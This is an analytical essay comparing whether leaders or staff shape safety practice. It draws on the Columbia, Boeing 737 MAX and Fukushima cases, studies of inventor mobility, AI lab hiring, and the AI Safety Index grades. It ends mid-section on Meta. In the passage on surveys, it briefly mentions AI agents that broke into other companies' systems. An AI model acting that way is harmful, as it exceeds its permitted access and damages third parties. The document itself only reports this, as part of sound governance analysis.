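During Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw it on film the next day but couldn't tell how bad the damage was, so three requests went out for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. The US military began preparing to take them. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked several managers, but not the engineers analysing the strike, whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. The managers knew of none, and she stopped the effort within 90 minutes of its start. On 1 February, Columbia broke up on its way home and all seven astronauts died.

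The engineers needed pictures to show that the damage was dangerous, but they couldn't get them without first showing that it was. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the analysis, wrote an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads.

In Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, staff can always investigate if they are willing to make the effort. But at NASA, the people with the right to decide also controlled what staff needed to investigate. Lab leaders have the same control whenever a safety team has to ask for computing power to run a test.

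Managers did listen to engineers, but they relied heavily on one, Calvin Schomburg, who expected nothing worse than a repair job after landing. He was an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but not on the carbon panels at the front of the wing, which the foam may also have hit. The engineers analysing the strike didn't find a danger to the flight either, although they were using software on a piece of debris 400 times larger than the standard one in its database. When experts disagree or are unsure, managers have a lot of freedom to choose whom to believe.

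Foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. They also had a reason to prefer the reassuring answer. If they decided that foam was dangerous, the next flight would have to wait, and NASA had promised to launch a key section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Senior managers told investigators that there was no undue pressure, but the workforce said there was, and the investigators believed the workforce. Some of the pressure came from the White House and Congress, which had demanded that the station programme prove it could keep to a budget and a schedule.

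The investigators called the way NASA managed the shuttle "as much a cause of the accident as the foam", in the text Spaceflight Now published. But they warned that replacing the managers involved wouldn't solve NASA's problems, because the organisation had influenced their choices in ways they might not have noticed.

### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether a single bad sensor could cause trouble. Boeing kept a design that relied on one sensor at a time and left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

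Engineers were partly to blame for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) lists "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers" as the first cause, followed by management's lack of transparency and poor oversight by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some of the faulty assumptions might have gone into the plane even if Boeing had let its engineers decide.

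Other engineers did object. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that nobody listened to specialists during the certification of the MAX and another airliner, the 787. They also described "relentless" schedule pressure on production staff. Managers at the regulator, the FAA, overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

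Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus had a rival plane, the A320neo. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that Rick Larsen, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, said senior managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms. Under a long-standing arrangement, Boeing employees also did some of the FAA's checking, so their pay and promotion depended on the company whose planes they were inspecting.

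In 2020 Congress ordered an expert panel to study this arrangement and Boeing's safety culture. The panel reviewed 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and more than 250 interviews, according to AirInsight. In its February 2024 report, the panel described a "disconnect" between senior management and workers. Koenig (2024) reported that employees who checked planes doubted they could raise problems without retaliation.

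Boeing had replaced its chief executive four years earlier, after the crashes, so this is a rare case in which outsiders examined a company's safety culture after a change of leader. The change evidently hadn't been enough to fix it, but this was a weak test because the new chief executive, David Calhoun, had been on Boeing's board since 2009.

The expert panel's members told the Senate Commerce Committee that Congress hadn't asked them to investigate particular incidents. Shortly before they reported, in January 2024, a serious one occurred when the cover over an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The FAA had already accepted all 53 of the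 expert panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### The trouble with studying disasters

In all three cases, investigators found senior people who had missed or dismissed a warning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody held a similar inquiry into organisations where senior people did the same and no accident followed.

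Suppose there are 1,000 refineries, and executives at 400 of them overrule a safety warning to save money. If overruling a warning makes no difference and 1% of all refineries have a disaster, investigators will find an overruled warning behind four of the ten disasters. If overruling a warning triples the risk to 3%, they will find one behind 12 of 18. An inquiry into any single disaster would look much the same in both cases, so investigators would also have to study the refineries that had no disaster to learn whether the executives' decisions raised the risk.

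Hindsight also makes the important memo easier to pick out than it was before the explosion. At Texas City, a manager and four coordinators oversaw safety reviews of 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant every year. Some of the many changes that led to no deaths must also have worried someone.

Investigators also have reasons to concentrate on failures and on senior leaders. Baker and colleagues said they had focused on BP's deficiencies rather than its strengths. Harold Gehman, who led the Columbia inquiry, said that a report on all the good things NASA does would be thicker than his own, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. Anyone who wants to prevent the next accident will naturally address the people who can change a whole company, even if mistakes lower down mattered just as much.

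These objections apply less to the Texas City evidence than to most other evidence. Before the explosion, people had written down their fears and been specific about the causes, and executives had received many of the warnings. But comparing a disaster with a success would be more convincing.

### Two nuclear plants and one tsunami

David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, has compared the company to the nuclear power industry. On 11 March 2011, the same earthquake and tsunami struck two nuclear plants on Japan's north-east coast.

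| | Onagawa | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Tohoku Electric | Tokyo Electric (TEPCO) |
| Height of main site above the sea | 14.8 metres | 10 metres |
| Height of tsunami, roughly | 13 metres | 14 to 15 metres |
| Result | All three reactors shut down safely | Three reactors melted down |

Yanosuke Hirai, an engineer and senior executive at Tohoku Electric, usually gets the credit for Onagawa's height. He knew about the region's ancient tsunamis and insisted on 14.8 metres when colleagues thought 12 would be enough. TEPCO, by contrast, dug away much of a 35-metre bluff to build Fukushima Daiichi closer to sea level, which made it easier to pump in cooling water.

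TEPCO's engineers did eventually understand the danger. In 2008 they calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. Sakae Muto, the executive they told, wanted outside experts to study the method first, and TEPCO still hadn't built a higher wall when the tsunami struck in 2011. Japanese courts later acquitted him of criminal negligence. Even knowing how high the water had risen, they didn't consider the 2008 estimate reliable enough to have required a shutdown.

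Engineers at both companies had warned of a large tsunami. The difference was whether somebody senior acted, which favours the view that leaders matter. But Hirai was an engineer as well as an executive, and he needed the company to accept his argument and pay for it. Tohoku Electric also kept revising its tsunami estimates and strengthening the site after his time. Airi Ryu and Najmedin Meshkati of the University of Southern California compared the two companies and gave much of the credit to Tohoku Electric's safety culture.

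Geography may have mattered as much as any of this. Onagawa lies on a coast where a tsunami killed about 22,000 people in 1896 and another killed thousands in 1933. People near Fukushima Daiichi had no recent memory of such a disaster. If the two companies had swapped sites, TEPCO might have built on high ground at Onagawa too.

Onagawa was also lucky. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, which left the site less than a metre above the water. Only one of its five outside power lines kept working. If the wave had been slightly higher, Hirai might now be remembered for wrongly judging that 14.8 metres was enough.

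### Alcoa under Paul O'Neill

People who believe that leaders determine safety often cite Paul O'Neill, who became chief executive of the aluminium company Alcoa in 1987 and told investors that his first priority was workers' safety. By his own figures, injuries that caused lost working time fell from 1.86 per 100 workers in 1987 to about 0.2 when he retired in 2000.

O'Neill required the heads of Alcoa's businesses to tell him about injuries within a day. In 1996 he dismissed a senior executive who hadn't told headquarters that fumes had made workers ill at a factory in Mexico.

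The figures people usually quote begin with O'Neill's arrival at Alcoa, so they can't show whether injuries were already falling. The company's injury rate in 1987 was already well below the national average, which suggests that his predecessors had taken safety seriously. Injury rates also fell across American industry in the 1990s, though much less steeply. Alcoa's fall of almost 90% is probably too large for any earlier trend to explain fully, and O'Neill deserves a good share of the credit.

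However, his achievement was in personal safety. It is good evidence that a determined chief executive can reduce a common and visible harm across a large company. BP's executives also reduced injuries before the explosion at the company's Texas City refinery, so Alcoa's injury rate doesn't show whether its smelters became less likely to have a major accident.

### Do reporting lines create the culture?

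Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied many industrial disasters, would probably pay more attention to O'Neill's rule about reporting injuries than to his personality. In *Organising for Safety* (2019), he argues that an organisation's structure creates its culture. People learn to care about what their bosses, bonuses and reporting lines reward. A company that wants more careful staff should therefore give its safety specialists their own reporting line to top management and the authority to intervene, rather than campaigning to change attitudes.

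Texas City fits his argument well. At Amoco, a process safety group had reported to a senior vice president. After the merger, BP saved money by breaking up the central safety organisation and dividing its work among the business units. Baker and colleagues found that this left "a number of weak process safety voices" who couldn't influence strategic decisions. The specialists still had their knowledge but no longer had a senior executive whose job was to listen to them.

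Executives design the structure, so Hopkins's argument supports the claim that leaders cause the differences between companies, but only over a decade or so. It implies that a new leader will change little in the first year or two, because reporting lines and bonus formulas, like the performance reviews in the Saskatchewan study, stay in place until somebody changes them.

Executives don't always determine a company's structure. Regulators can require an independent safety officer, and a merger can unintentionally end a good arrangement. Staff can also design part of the structure. OpenAI's rule that on-call teams should pause unexplained activity after 30 minutes is the kind of structural change Hopkins recommends, and it would be useful to know who proposed it.

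Leaders may also leave a bad structure alone until a disaster forces them to change it. After Deepwater Horizon, BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, set up a central safety division with the power to intervene in the business units, a step his predecessors also had the authority to take.

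## Are researchers interchangeable between labs?

If structure creates culture, as Hopkins argues, it shouldn't matter much which researchers a lab employs, because they will soon learn from its bonuses and reporting lines how careful to be. People who hold the popular view reach the same conclusion, but their reason is that researchers have similar training and often move between labs.

That argument is mostly about skill. Two researchers could have identical training and do each other's jobs equally well, but still differ a lot in their values and make different choices when safety conflicts with speed.

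Suppose the testers at Alder and Birch, the two invented labs, are equally skilled. In a year, each group finds 100 strange results that could mean either a dangerous model or a faulty test. Alder's testers pause work to investigate 60 of them, and Birch's investigate 20. If the labs swap testers and let them work as they are used to, Birch will investigate 60 and Alder 20, although nobody's skill has changed. So equally skilled staff are interchangeable only if they also have similar values or something stops them from acting on their values. For example, a rule that work must pause for an investigation after every strange result would make both groups investigate all 100.

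Some differences in researchers' skill also affect safety, but many don't. For example, a lab that loses its best designer of training methods may build worse models but still test them the same way.

### What workers carry to a new job

Economists have mostly studied skill, because they can count what people produce. Patents are especially convenient, since they record both the inventor and the company that owns the invention, so economists can follow inventors from firm to firm, much as Bertrand and Schoar followed managers.

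Bhaskarabhatla, Hegde and Peeters (2017), in *Human Capital, Firm Capabilities, and Innovation*, explain the method with three imaginary inventors. A works for firm X and produces two patents. B produces four at X, then moves to firm Y and produces six. C works for Y and produces three. B's move suggests working at Y is worth two extra patents. At X, C would have produced only one, so C is less productive than A despite having more patents.

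The whole estimate depends on B. If B had a lucky spell at Y, the method overestimates Y's contribution and underestimates C's. If nobody moved between the firms, the method wouldn't work, because an economist couldn't tell a good firm from a firm full of good people. *Managerial Attributes and Executive Compensation* (Graham, Li and Qiu, 2011) makes this point about company bosses.

*Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (2020), by Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues, is the published version of the patent study. It used 37 years of American patents and estimated that inventors' own abilities were five to ten times as important as firms' capabilities in explaining differences in output. The data covered more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies, according to NYU Stern's *Why Are Workers at Some Companies More Innovative Than Others?* In the 2017 draft, employers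 mattered least in computing and electronics, the fields closest to AI.

Inventors differ greatly in skill and take most of it with them when they leave. AI researchers probably do too, which would help explain their pay. A lab that hires prolific inventors gets more inventions, but patent records don't show whether it also becomes more cautious.

#### How much people produce and how they work

The way people choose to work is a closer comparison to safety practice. In *The role of human capital*, Liu, Mao and Tian (2023) studied this alongside output for 204,678 inventors at 5,722 firms between 1970 and 2003. They called a patent exploitative if at least 60% of its citations were to knowledge the firm already used, and exploratory if at least 60% were to knowledge from elsewhere. The table shows how much of the variation explained by their model came from lasting differences between inventors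 and how much came from lasting differences between firms.

| | Inventors | Firms | Inventors ÷ firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | 53.1% | 8.4% | 6.3 |
| Citations each patent received | 62.2% | 7.2% | 8.6 |
| Share of patents that were exploitative | 55.5% | 38.5% | 1.4 |
| Share of patents that were exploratory | 49.8% | 37.6% | 1.3 |

Employers had little to do with how much an inventor produced but a great deal to do with whether the work was exploratory or exploitative. Part of the second finding may come from how Liu and colleagues measured it, since they compared each patent with what the firm already knew, and the same idea could count as exploratory at one company and exploitative at another. Still, if safety practice is more like a way of working than a quantity of output, the five-to-ten figure greatly overstates how much of it researchers would take to another lab.

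The balance also shifted towards firms when inventors found it harder to leave. Courts in some American states adopted a doctrine that can stop employees who know trade secrets from joining another firm. In five such states, inventors mattered 1.7 times as much as firms for exploitative work before the change and 0.8 times as much after it. For exploratory work, the ratio fell from 1.3 to 0.6. These estimates are imprecise, but Liu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a firm has more say over which ideas go ahead when people can't easily leave.

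By that reasoning, researchers who can join a rival right away should have unusual freedom over how they work, but not all researchers can. Nolan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that Google DeepMind was reportedly using contracts that barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months, on full pay.

#### Stars who fade

Some knowledge workers do much worse after changing employers than inventors do. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Harvard Business Review, 2004), Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. When a bank hired a star, the star's performance fell sharply and the group they joined also worked less well. They report seeing the same pattern among chief executives, researchers and software developers.

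In a later paper, *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Groysberg, Lee and Nanda found that the decline lasted at least five years on average. It was worst for analysts who joined a weaker firm and for those who moved alone. Analysts who moved between equally good firms recovered after two years, and those who joined a better firm or brought teammates along had no significant decline.

The difference between analysts and inventors may be smaller than it looks. In the 2017 draft on patents, inventors were also less consistent right after a move, though they mostly recovered. Analysts may depend more on their colleagues and their bank's resources.

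A safety tester who moves alone from Alder to Birch leaves behind familiar test software, colleagues who know its faults, and managers who trust the tester's judgement. With worse tools, the tester could find fewer problems while caring as much as ever, and an observer might wrongly conclude that Birch's culture had made the tester careless. A whole team that moved together would be a better test of whether researchers stay as cautious when they change labs.

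#### The people in between

Most arguments about the labs compare chief executives with researchers and leave out the managers between them. *People and Process, Suits and Innovators* (Mollick, 2011) found that such managers mattered a great deal in the computer game industry. Mollick analysed 854 PC games with total revenue of about $4 billion. Because games have credits, like films, he could follow 537 producers and 739 designers across 395 companies. A designer thinks up the game, while a producer manages the project, keeping it to budget and schedule and coordinating a core team of about 50 people.

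Mollick found that producers accounted for 22.3% of the variation in revenue, companies for 21.3% and designers for 7.4%, with about 49% unexplained. He had expected designers to account for more of it than producers, because creative talent varies so widely. When he included only people who had worked at more than one company, the producers' share rose slightly to 24.1% and the companies' share fell to 15.5%.

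A company might have given its best producers its most promising games, which would make those producers look better than they were. Mollick thought this unlikely to matter much, partly because designers' ideas usually determined who worked on a game, and partly because the results held for people who had changed companies, whose new bosses knew less about them. The figure for companies is also uncertain, because it probably includes the work of executives and marketers whom the credits left out, and because it rose to 31% when he didn't adjust for a game's genre and publisher.

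A lab's team leads have much the same job as these producers, although the finding about producers concerns revenue rather than safety. Zohar and Luria found supervisors to be just as important in factories. Middle managers "are not interchangeable parts in an organization", Mollick said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Middle Managers May Be the Most Important People in Your Company*. If that is true of labs, swapping researchers while keeping the team leads could change little, and people might wrongly conclude that individuals below the top don't matter.

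### How staff come to resemble their lab

None of these studies measured values, but there is good reason to expect them to differ between employers. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that "the people make the place". He said that organisations attract people who like what they do, select those who seem to fit, and lose many of those who turn out not to, so the staff as a group become more alike over time. This sorting can make two companies very different even if neither changes anyone's mind.

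Departures alone can make a lab's staff much less cautious. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 40 of whom are cautious. In one year, half of the cautious ones leave in frustration, along with six of the other 60. The lab now has 74 researchers, of whom 20, or 27%, are cautious, even though it hired no one and no one changed their mind.

Schneider's argument is almost the reverse of Hopkins's, since it implies that the people determine the structure. Both processes can operate at once, and either would produce a lab whose staff, rules and leaders suit one another.

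Inventors do seem to sort themselves between firms, though more by colleagues than by company. Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues found that talented inventors went to firms that employed other talented inventors but whose own capabilities were weak. Liu and colleagues found that inventors tended to join firms whose approach differed from theirs, but where their new colleagues worked much as they did. If safety researchers behave the same way, then whatever its chief executive thinks, a lab might attract cautious people because other cautious people already work there.

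#### The part that belongs to neither side

Sorting makes it hard to divide the credit for safety practice between leaders and staff, and some simple algebra shows why. Suppose the typical lab finishes its safety tests before seven releases in ten. Let L be the amount that a particular lab's leaders add to or subtract from that figure, and S the amount that its staff add or subtract:

Safety practice = 7 + L + S

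The variance of this figure across labs is:

Var(L + S) = Var(L) + Var(S) + 2Cov(L, S)

The last term contains the covariance of L and S, which is positive when careful leaders tend to have careful staff, negative when they tend to have careless staff, and zero when there is no pattern.

Suppose there are two more invented labs, Cedar and Elm, alongside Alder and Birch. Two of the four labs have careful leaders (+1) and two have careless ones (−1). Staff are split the same way, with careful staff at two labs and careless staff at the other two. At first, staff are not sorted by whether they share their leaders' views. Then Cedar's careless staff and Elm's careful staff swap labs, so that everyone works for leaders who think as they do.

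| | Leaders (L) | Staff before sorting | Tests finished | Staff after sorting | Tests finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | +1 | +1 | 9 in 10 | +1 | 9 in 10 |
| Cedar | +1 | −1 | 7 in 10 | +1 | 9 in 10 |
| Elm | −1 | +1 | 7 in 10 | −1 | 5 in 10 |
| Birch | −1 | −1 | 5 in 10 | −1 | 5 in 10 |

Before sorting, the leaders' variance is 1, the staff's is 1 and the covariance is 0, so the total variance is 2. After sorting, both variances are still 1, but the covariance is now 1 and counts twice, so the total is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Nobody has become more or less careful, and the total has doubled only because careful leaders and careful staff now work in the same labs.

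Each of the sorted labs has either a careful leader and careful staff or a careless leader and careless staff. A researcher who studied only the leaders would therefore attribute all of the variance to them, and one who studied only the staff would attribute it all to the staff. Wernicke and colleagues attributed 30% of the variation in firms' social responsibility to chief executives, but that estimate could have the same problem if firms' staff changed along with their leaders.

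The effects of firms and inventors can be just as hard to separate in real data. Adding firms to Liu and colleagues' analysis of exploitative patents raised the share of variation it explained, adjusted for the number of terms, by 22.0 percentage points. Adding inventors instead raised it by 26.2 points. Adding both raised it by only 27.6 points, so 20.6 of those points could be attributed to either firms or inventors. Much of this overlap probably arises because about 88% of the inventors in the analysis never changed firms. The estimated split between inventors and firms therefore depends heavily on the other 12%.

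Who deserves credit for the shared term depends on how the match came about, which we can't work out with more algebra. If Cedar's leaders replaced careless staff with careful ones, it seems fair to credit the leaders. If Elm's careful staff chose to leave for Cedar, they deserve at least some of the credit.

At Anthropic, the influence of leaders is difficult to separate from that of staff. Its founders reportedly shared a worry about OpenAI's safeguards before some of them became the new lab's leaders. Later recruits may have joined because of Dario Amodei, colleagues they admired, or a reputation the whole founding group had created.

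The formula also assumes that the two parts simply add up. At a real lab, a careful tester might achieve a lot under a leader who acts on test results and almost nothing under one who ignores them.

### Who moves where, and why

The best figures on movement between labs come from an analysis by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which Nolan reported in June 2025. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

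Such lopsided movement would be odd if researchers saw the labs as much the same, but it doesn't have to reflect values. A small, fast-growing company has more vacancies to fill and fewer employees who could leave. Google DeepMind's contracts may also have kept some people from leaving for a rival. Employees told SignalFire that Anthropic gave researchers autonomy and welcomed debate, and it also offered flexible work and clear career paths. Developers liked its models too. Nolan thought its commitment to safety had attracted some top engineers, among them Jan Leike, who had criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" first. So safety was one of several attractions, and the ratios don't show how much each one mattered.

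The retention figures suggest that sorting could work quickly. OpenAI had lost about a third of its recent recruits. A lab that grows fast and replaces people at that rate could have a very different staff within two or three years, so a leader could make the workforce more or less cautious in that time.

The best-known moves of 2026 went in several directions. Noam Shazeer went from Google DeepMind to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, went to Anthropic, according to Axios. Several of the researchers Meta had recruited at great expense soon left, some for OpenAI.

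OpenAI also got former employees back from Thinking Machines Lab, a rival founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In January, three members of the lab's founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI together (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*). Another co-founder, Lilian Weng, left in the summer, and Axios relayed a report that she was also rejoining OpenAI. These moves by well-known researchers can't show whether Anthropic kept its advantage among ordinary engineers.

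Money explains many of these moves. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that it was the main reason for the January departures, and that people were getting "insane packages" to return. Computing power probably mattered too, because young labs struggle to buy enough chips for the research their staff want to do. The same researcher also mentioned frustration about the company's unclear product plans, though they had since become clearer.

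Top researchers told Axios that they also cared about influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to use their preferred technical approach. Ideology, status and ambition played a part too. Some were in a hurry because they expected AI to take over more of their work and reduce their bargaining power.

People who change labs for money or chips aren't sorting themselves by their views on safety. If most moves are like this, they will mix cautious and incautious people and make the labs' workforces more alike. A source told Axios that Amodei has worried that new recruits come to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. In the formula's terms, he worries that the covariance is shrinking. Anthropic's early staff joined a small company with an unusual purpose, but by September 2026 it was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, as Nolan (2026) reported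 in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Even if researchers weren't interchangeable between labs in 2022, they may be becoming more so every year.

### What staff believe

Jacob Coxon is one of the few people who have described the values of two labs' staff from the inside. He spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before he resigned in September 2026. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan explains that they believed no rival would act as responsibly, so the safest course was for Anthropic to build very powerful AI before anyone else.

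Coxon had the advantage of judging both workforces by the same standard. But he worked at the two labs at different times, and opinion across the industry may have changed in between. He could have known only a fraction of the staff at either company, and his colleagues in training research may have differed from those in safety or product teams. He was also explaining why he had left, which gave him a reason to stress what alarmed him.

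Even so, his comparison doesn't fully support either side of the argument. If he is right, the two workforces hold different beliefs, so researchers aren't interchangeable in that respect. But he also concluded that "neither company is acting responsibly". Anthropic's staff took the danger more seriously, and they saw it as a reason to keep building because they believed their rivals were irresponsible. Swapping them with OpenAI's staff might therefore change how people at each lab talked about the danger much more than how fast either lab trained its next model.

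A researcher's values have at least two parts that matter for safety: how dangerous they think AI is, and what they are willing to give up because of it. A researcher who puts the risk of disaster at 20% may still support an early launch if they trust no other lab, while a colleague who puts it at 2% may insist on finishing every test because that is what careful engineers do.

#### Rank may matter as much as employer

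Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI, wrote in response to Coxon, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He was speaking for himself, not the company.

His remark goes against both the common picture of worried researchers working under complacent bosses and the Brookings author's expectation that staff would use their power more responsibly than leaders. But people can be concerned without being careful, and Nolan reports that Marks also said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

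Senior people might be more worried because they see more of what unreleased models can do. The difference could also come from who joined early, since people who joined when the labs were small and obscure had to believe that AI would be tremendously important, and many of them are now senior. Amodei's reported worry about recruits who come for the money would fit the second explanation. If it is correct, junior staff won't necessarily become more worried as they are promoted, and the labs could have less worried leaders in ten years.

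One lab's researchers can also be more worried about AI than another's just because more of them are senior. Suppose that at both Alder and Birch, 70% of senior researchers and 30% of junior ones are very worried. If half of Alder's researchers are senior but only a fifth of Birch's are, 50% of Alder's researchers will be very worried, compared with 38% of Birch's. Coxon could have noticed a gap like that between OpenAI and Anthropic even if people of the same rank held the same views at both.

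Public statements won't reveal much about who is right. According to Axios, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, was an exception. He publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

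Surveys let people answer anonymously, but the best-known results cover the whole field and don't compare labs. In 2022 AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning researchers about the long-term effects of AI. The typical respondent saw a 5% chance that it would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about humans losing control of advanced AI, as Nolan recounts. The survey was done long before AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The staff petition for a way to slow AI development shows that people at several labs were worried, but not what share of each lab's staff felt that way.

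To compare labs, a survey would have to ask the same questions at each one and separate the answers by rank and type of work. It would also help to ask researchers whether they would delay a launch by a week over a test result that had a one in ten chance of being a real danger, and whether their answer would change if a rival was about to launch first. These answers would test the claim that researchers are interchangeable better than estimates of extinction risk would, because, by Coxon's account, people can be very frightened of AI and keep building it.

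## Do differences between labs follow their leaders?

Without such a survey, outsiders have to compare labs by what they publish and by what goes wrong. If leaders set safety practice, labs with different leaders should differ in practice, and a lab that changes its leaders should change its practice afterwards.

### How outsiders grade the labs

The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas:

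- risk assessment, such as testing for dangerous abilities
- current harms, including benchmark results and real incidents
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI as capable as people or more so
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing

The experts included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the governance researcher Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each expert chose how to weight the 37 indicators, and not all graded every area. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers on the American scale, where A is 4.0, C is 2.0 and F is 0. It averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six areas.

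The table shows the overall scores from this edition and the previous two (July and December 2025). The last column comes from the 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, who scored only the commitments in companies' safety frameworks.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Framework study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | 33% |
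| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | 20% |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 (D−) | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 (D−) | – |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | – |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) | – |

Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria based on practices in older industries, which partly explains the low percentages. A company that copied the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would still score only 54%.

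The two rankings of the five best-known labs differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the rankings were independent, because SaferAI, which produced the framework study, also supplied indicators and evidence for the index's framework grades. The institute's experts did their own grading but started from much of the same material.

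Other measures give different results. Stelling and colleagues note that AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and technical reports, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found in 2025 that Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose safety grades differ widely, all scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as their size.

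### A serious tone and a failing grade

One of the framework study's criteria, "tone from the top", seems well suited to testing the top-down claim. It measures how clearly a framework expresses the leadership's commitment to managing risk. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10%. In its framework, xAI says it "seriously considers safety and security" and warns about loss of control.

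Yet xAI then fell from fourth to seventh in the index, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The gap between words and practice was visible even within xAI's framework. It did well on tone but scored 5% for its measures to reduce risk, the lowest of the twelve companies, and 0% for describing how xAI would keep its models from being stolen.

This means outsiders shouldn't use a leader's published words to predict how a lab behaves, but it doesn't refute the top-down claim. A lawyer or a policy team can write a serious paragraph without the chief executive meaning any of it. Leaders influence practice through budgets, deadlines and appointments, which the criterion doesn't measure.

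Elon Musk personally supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found his company xAI largely silent on other policy questions and saw a gap between his statements and the company's actions. They found a similar gap at Google DeepMind, between Demis Hassabis's public messages and Google's conduct in politics.

### Looking inside one lab over time

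Comparing Meta with Anthropic can't separate the effect of their leaders from the effects of their other differences, including owners, products and age. Comparing Meta in 2025 with Meta in 2026 controls for whatever stayed the same, as the firm effect did in Bertrand and Schoar's study of executives. It doesn't control for what changed other than the leaders, and a lot usually changes at a frontier lab.

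| | Meta | xAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Mark Zuckerberg throughout; Alexandr Wang took over AI in June 2025 | Elon Musk throughout | Demis Hassabis until 5 August 2026, then Koray Kavukcuoglu |
| Staff | Hired from rivals in summer 2025; several recruits soon left | Half of its 12 founders had left by February 2026 | Noam Shazeer, John Jumper and Jeff Dean left in 2026 |
| Safety framework | First version February 2025; fuller one by June 2026 | Draft February 2025; weaker final version August 2025 | New versions February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026 |
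| Testing and safety reports | More internal and outside testing by June 2026 | Released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report | Detailed safety report, October 2026 |

The next table shows how the index grades changed from December 2025 to July 2026.

| | Meta | xAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D to D+ | D to D− | C+ to C+ |
| Current harms | D+ to D− | F to F | C to C |
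| Safety frameworks | D+ to C− | D+ to D | C+ to C |
| Existential safety | F to F | F to F | D to D |
| Governance and accountability | D to D+ | D to F | C− to C− |
| Information sharing | D− to D+ | C to D | C to B− |

#### Meta: new AI chief, new researchers

Wang had founded Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. Zuckerberg put him in charge of Meta's AI work and hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The index's July 2025 edition is a good baseline because, according to the institute's report, its scores didn't reflect Meta's announcement of its superintelligence effort.

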